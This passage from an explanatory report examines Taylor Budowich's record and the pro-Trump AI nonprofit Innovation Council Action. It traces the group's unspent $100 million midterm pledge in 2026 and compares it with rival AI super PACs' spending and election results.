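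No known public document or news report shows Budowich drafting, negotiating or deciding AI policy, and none describes dealings between him and Sacks while both worked for Trump in 2025, though they may well have met. Congress was arguing over the ten-year ban on state AI laws that spring and summer. As an official in charge of communications, Budowich could easily have helped promote the administration's position, but his titles alone do not show that he did.

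Budowich's lack of AI experience probably mattered little. The administration had already set out the policy that Innovation Council Action wanted to promote, and the group needed someone to raise money, choose races and speak for Trump's side. Leading the Future had similarly hired two political operatives, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, to run its network.

The group also needed someone the White House trusted, after the trouble over Leading the Future's links to Democrats. Popular Information quoted Stephen Miller, a fellow deputy chief of staff to Trump, praising Budowich's loyalty. The newsletter did not date the remark, and it came from a colleague, but it is fair evidence of how people close to Trump regarded Budowich. Donors who wanted to please the White House would have noticed that reputation more than his knowledge of AI.

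Budowich was among the aides who helped with Trump's second inaugural address. According to *Regime Change*, a 2026 book by Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan, he persuaded Trump not to refer to participants in the Capitol attack as "hostages". The episode suggests that he could tell Trump to leave something out. It is also slightly at odds with the label "January 6 operative", though it may have reflected a judgment about tone rather than a change of heart, and it does not alter what he did in 2020.

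### The Associated Press lawsuit

Budowich's best-known act in the White House was publicly defending its ban on Associated Press (AP) reporters at some events. Trump had renamed the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" in January 2025, but the AP, a global news agency, kept using the old name. On February 11 the White House began barring AP reporters from small events in places such as the Oval Office and Air Force One. Budowich accused the agency of spreading misinformation. The White House later confirmed in court that Trump himself had made the decision to bar the reporters.

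The AP sued Budowich, Leavitt and Wiles in their official capacities. In April, Judge Trevor McFadden ordered the White House to lift the restrictions while the case continued. He wrote that if the government admits some journalists, it cannot shut out others "because of their viewpoints" (quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *The Associated Press v. Budowich*, 2025).

The government appealed. On June 6, a D.C. Circuit panel suspended most of McFadden's injunction but left it in force for the East Room, a larger space used for public events (*Associated Press v. Taylor Budowich*, 2025). Budowich called the ruling a "victory for democracy", according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds White House restrictions on Associated Press* (2025). In July, the full appeals court declined to restore the injunction, and a brief by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press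 (2025) lists oral argument for November 24. The case was still going on in late September 2026, and the appeals court had ruled only preliminarily that Trump could exclude the AP from some highly restricted areas, according to Boone's *A White House press ban was lifted this week* (2026).

The lawsuit has no connection to AI. Budowich's name comes first in its title because he was one of the officials responsible for carrying out the ban. The case is relevant to his appointment mainly because it shows he was willing to defend Trump's decisions in public, even against an organization with many allies in the press.

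### His departure and his lobbying firm

Budowich left the White House at the end of September 2025 to work in the private sector. Besides leading the AI nonprofit, he founded a lobbying firm, The Sovereign Advisors. AI companies could pay him through the firm as well as through donations to the nonprofit, but none is publicly known to have hired the firm.

Lobbying disclosures may identify such a client. A firm that lobbies the federal government must generally register each client that pays it more than a modest threshold, then file quarterly reports listing the issues it worked on and roughly how much it earned. If an AI company hired Budowich's firm to lobby Congress on preemption, the company's name would normally become public. The reports could show a financial relationship between Budowich and the AI industry that the nonprofit's own filings would not.

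Federal ethics law also limited what he could do for either organization. Former assistants to the president generally fall under the strictest category of section 207 of the federal criminal code. For two years after leaving, they may not contact their former office, or the most senior officials elsewhere in the executive branch, to seek official action on someone else's behalf. For Budowich, that period would run until late September 2027, past the midterms. A separate, permanent ban covers specific matters, such as a contract or lawsuit, in which a former official was personally and substantially involved.

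Suppose the AI group wanted the White House to threaten to veto a bill that left state AI laws in place. Budowich could not lawfully call a former White House colleague to ask for this on the group's behalf. He could pay for advertisements demanding the veto, advise the group on whom to approach, and lobby members of Congress himself, since the two-year ban does not cover them. A colleague at the group who was not legally restricted could call the White House. The rules also do not stop officials from publicly supporting an outside group run by a former colleague.

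## What the group did between April and the November election

Reporters who looked for Innovation Council Action's $100 million found no evidence that any of it had been spent on the midterms. Transformer published the first detailed search on June 17, 2026, eleven weeks after the launch.

### Three filings in two days

On April 29 Charles Gantt, then an officer and director of the nonprofit, filed to dissolve it. Eleven minutes later he filed to revoke the dissolution. The next day he filed to close Innovation Council PAC, the super PAC he had served as treasurer since October.

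Neither Gantt nor the group has publicly explained the first filing. He may have picked the wrong organization by mistake, since he closed the PAC a day later. A group that had decided to shut down probably wouldn't have reversed the decision so quickly, so the episode is poor evidence of trouble inside the nonprofit.

The PAC's closing is more informative because it left the group without a super PAC, the obvious way to spend heavily on candidates, six months before the election. The PAC had raised and spent nothing, and the group could still register another.

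A spokesperson told Transformer that reporting on the group's spending and structure "remains accurate, and was never tied to the PAC in question". The spokesperson also called the story "wishful thinking" by people who had failed to sell it to "more reputable publications". Transformer replied that nobody had offered it the story and that it had checked the FEC's site out of curiosity.

The group may well have planned to use a different committee. But The New York Times reported in March that a super PAC was expected, so if that was still true in June, the group still intended to have one. No such committee is publicly known. The spokesperson also didn't say how much the group had raised or spent, which would have been the simplest way to answer the story.

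### What Transformer searched

Transformer searched federal and state records and the public ad libraries of Meta and Google. Each search could miss certain kinds of spending.

| Where Transformer looked | What it found | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| FEC reports of independent expenditures | Nothing from the group | Advertisements on AI policy that do not ask for a vote |
| FEC reports of gifts to political committees | Nothing from the group | Grants to other nonprofits |
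| Meta and Google advertising libraries | No advertisements | Television, radio, X and payments to influencers |

State elections are harder to rule out, because each state keeps its own records of political spending.

In late April the group posted a YouTube video that praised American AI companies and included a clip of Trump. By mid-June the video had only 15 views, so the group had almost certainly not paid to promote it. The group was more active on X, where it posted favorable news about AI and clips from *All-In*, the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts.

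By then Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million on the primaries and Public First more than $13 million. Budowich's warning to policymakers who did not stand with Trump would have mattered most in Republican primaries, many of which were already over. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican legislator who had openly defied the White House by refusing to drop his AI transparency bill, won his June race for the state Senate, Axios reported. The group is not known to have opposed him.

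Transformer allowed that the group might simply be waiting for the general election.

### From July to December

The original announcement continued to shape news coverage. On July 9, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) named Innovation Council Action beside Leading the Future as one of the super PACs leading the industry's spending, although the group was not a super PAC and had no known election spending. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reviewed the committees' second-quarter filings and listed the money held by Leading the Future, three committees tied to Public First Action and a new pro-regulation group called Guardrails Alliance. The list did not include Budowich's group.

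The group became more visible in the second half of the year. In August it sponsored an AI policy event with Breitbart News, a conservative outlet, where Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke. In the last days of October its director of government affairs, Nicholas Elliott, registered as a lobbyist. Hashim reported both facts. In his November 6 article, the latest published check of the group's finances, he wrote that the $100 million had "never materialized" and that Transformer could find no gifts to other PACs.

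"Never materialized" is well supported as a description of election spending. A large advertising campaign for candidates should have been visible by the time Hashim wrote, because 24-hour reports were due in the final weeks. The evidence doesn't show that the group never had the money, since outsiders cannot see the nonprofit's bank balance.

A late gift from the group to someone else's super PAC is a little harder to rule out, because committees did not have to report contributions received after October 14 until December 3, nearly a month after his article. No news outlet is known to have reported such a gift.

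The group is also not known to have published a scorecard or publicly endorsed a candidate. The missing scorecard is more surprising, because lack of money does not explain it. Rating lawmakers takes a few staff members and a website, and the group had at least begun the work by March. It may have shared its ratings privately with donors or lawmakers. It may also have decided that grading Republicans would do more harm than good while the party was defending a narrow House majority, though no one involved has said so.

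### What the tax returns will add

The group's annual returns should eventually fill some of these gaps. If it uses the calendar year, its 2025 return was due on May 15, 2026, or on November 16 with the usual six-month extension. No published copy is known. Anyone can ask the group for a copy, as CREW did with Tea Party Express, but that return would cover only the months before the launch.

The 2026 return is due on May 17, 2027, or November 15 with an extension. The return should list the year's total income and spending, the highest-paid outside contractors and the larger grants to other organizations. If the group gave millions of dollars to another nonprofit in 2026, the public may not learn of it until a year after the election.

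### Paid posts by influencers

Some of the group's work may have reached the public through people who did not say they were being paid. On November 16, Model Republic reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles, most of them favorable to the AI industry, in at least two dozen campaigns. The posts used shortened links that passed through a tracking service, which Model Republic connected to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers according to how many people click or sign up.

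Several of these campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action, partly because they promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, its senior policy adviser. That makes the group a plausible client, but a publisher, a donor or another organization with the same views could also have paid to circulate Schachtel's work. Model Republic found no payment from the group, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

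Hashim also mentioned other evidence that paid influencers had spread some of the group's videos. That evidence came from the Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, so the two findings do not come from independent sources.

Posts like these generally don't have to appear in FEC reports if they discuss AI policy without mentioning candidates. The amounts paid are unknown. Paying 80 people by the click could cost a lot over a year, but it seems unlikely to use up much of $100 million.

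### What the rival groups spent

The rival networks' activity is much better documented. Sledge used FEC records and independent race ratings to track their spending until late October. After the vote, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gave totals from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and from other outlets' reporting.

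| Spending | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| The part of this spent for or against Alex Bores | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| Leading the Future, general election | About $10 million | Stan |
| All AI super PACs, House and Senate races, whole cycle | $79 million | Stan |
| Innovation Council Action, federal elections | None found | Transformer |

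All the AI super PACs together therefore spent less on congressional races than Budowich's group had said it would spend alone.

Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The share probably rose in the last days. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on South Carolina's Senate race, which alone is about 6 percent of the $79 million total. Sledge may have counted that seat as safe, since South Carolina usually elects Republicans. Either way, the industry put most of its money into primaries, where fewer people vote and a few million dollars can matter more.

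Public First Action is the most useful comparison because it is the same kind of nonprofit as Innovation Council Action. Public First Action gave $15.4 million to its Democratic super PAC, $7.9 million to its Republican one and $1 million to a third that works with both parties, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). If Budowich's group had funded a super PAC on a similar scale before mid-October, FEC filings would show that too.

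Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Different voters also received opposite messages. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another calling the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First's committees similarly supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with advertisements suited to each party's voters.

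An openly pro-Trump group could not easily have copied this approach. It could have left AI out of its ads, but it could hardly have attacked Trump to help a friendly Democrat.

### How their candidates did

The South Carolina money went to Darline Graham, the Republican candidate. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan, citing a Fortune tally of the closest races, reported that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although Republicans it had supported were among the losers.

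These defeats are weak evidence that AI money hurt the candidates who received it. Democrats did well across the country, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that they would take over the majority in January. Republicans in close races would have struggled that year no matter who paid for their advertising. The tally also leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money and its candidates could expect to win without help.

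The result in New York was also mixed. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, that was slightly more than Sledge had counted. Bores, who helped write New York's AI law, lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get an opponent of regulation.

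In October, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

### Did public hostility keep the group quiet?

Public hostility is a well-supported explanation for why the industry's other groups were cautious. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. The measures concerned local building projects, not AI regulation, but a candidate accepting the AI industry's help would have had reason to worry about them.

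Opponents also used such help against candidates. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, and put spending on the advertisements at roughly $60 million. One attacked Laurie Buckhout, the North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, for being backed by an AI super PAC. The Tech Oversight Project urged Democrats to keep using the message, so it had an interest in making the trend look strong, but the advertisements show that many campaigns thought the subject would win votes.

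Some Republicans drew the same conclusion after the election. Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should turn Trump's accord with AI companies into law. Within days of the vote, the White House canceled a technology panel that was to include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026).

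This explanation is conjecture in Innovation Council Action's case, because nobody at the group has said that unpopularity changed its plans. Unpopularity could explain why the group stayed out of the autumn campaign, but not why it had no visible spending in April, May or June, when both rival networks were spending millions on primaries.

### Was the money elsewhere, or was there less of it?

The election passed with no known spending by the group. This made it much less likely that the group had been saving its money for the general election, which was a reasonable explanation in June. It may have kept a reserve for the next Congress or the 2028 campaign, as Leading the Future did with its $20 million, but that is conjecture. Hiring a lobbyist just before the vote suggests that the group planned to continue working, but does not show that it had a large balance.

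There is good evidence that the group worked outside the FEC's reporting system. The Breitbart event, the lobbying and the posts on X would not normally appear in a report on election spending. The claim that it spent close to $100 million this way is conjecture and probably false. Public advertising is hard to hide and reporters were watching the group closely, although they could more easily have missed large grants to other nonprofits.

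The group may never have raised most of the $100 million. This is also conjecture, but it fits the known facts better than the alternatives. The group closed an empty super PAC, left a promotional video at 15 views and is not known to have spent anything on candidates in a year when Trump's party badly needed help. When Transformer asked about the closed PAC, the group's spokesperson defended the earlier coverage of its spending without naming a figure. A group with $100 million could have behaved this way, but it would have given up its best chance to show lawmakers that Budowich's warning was serious.
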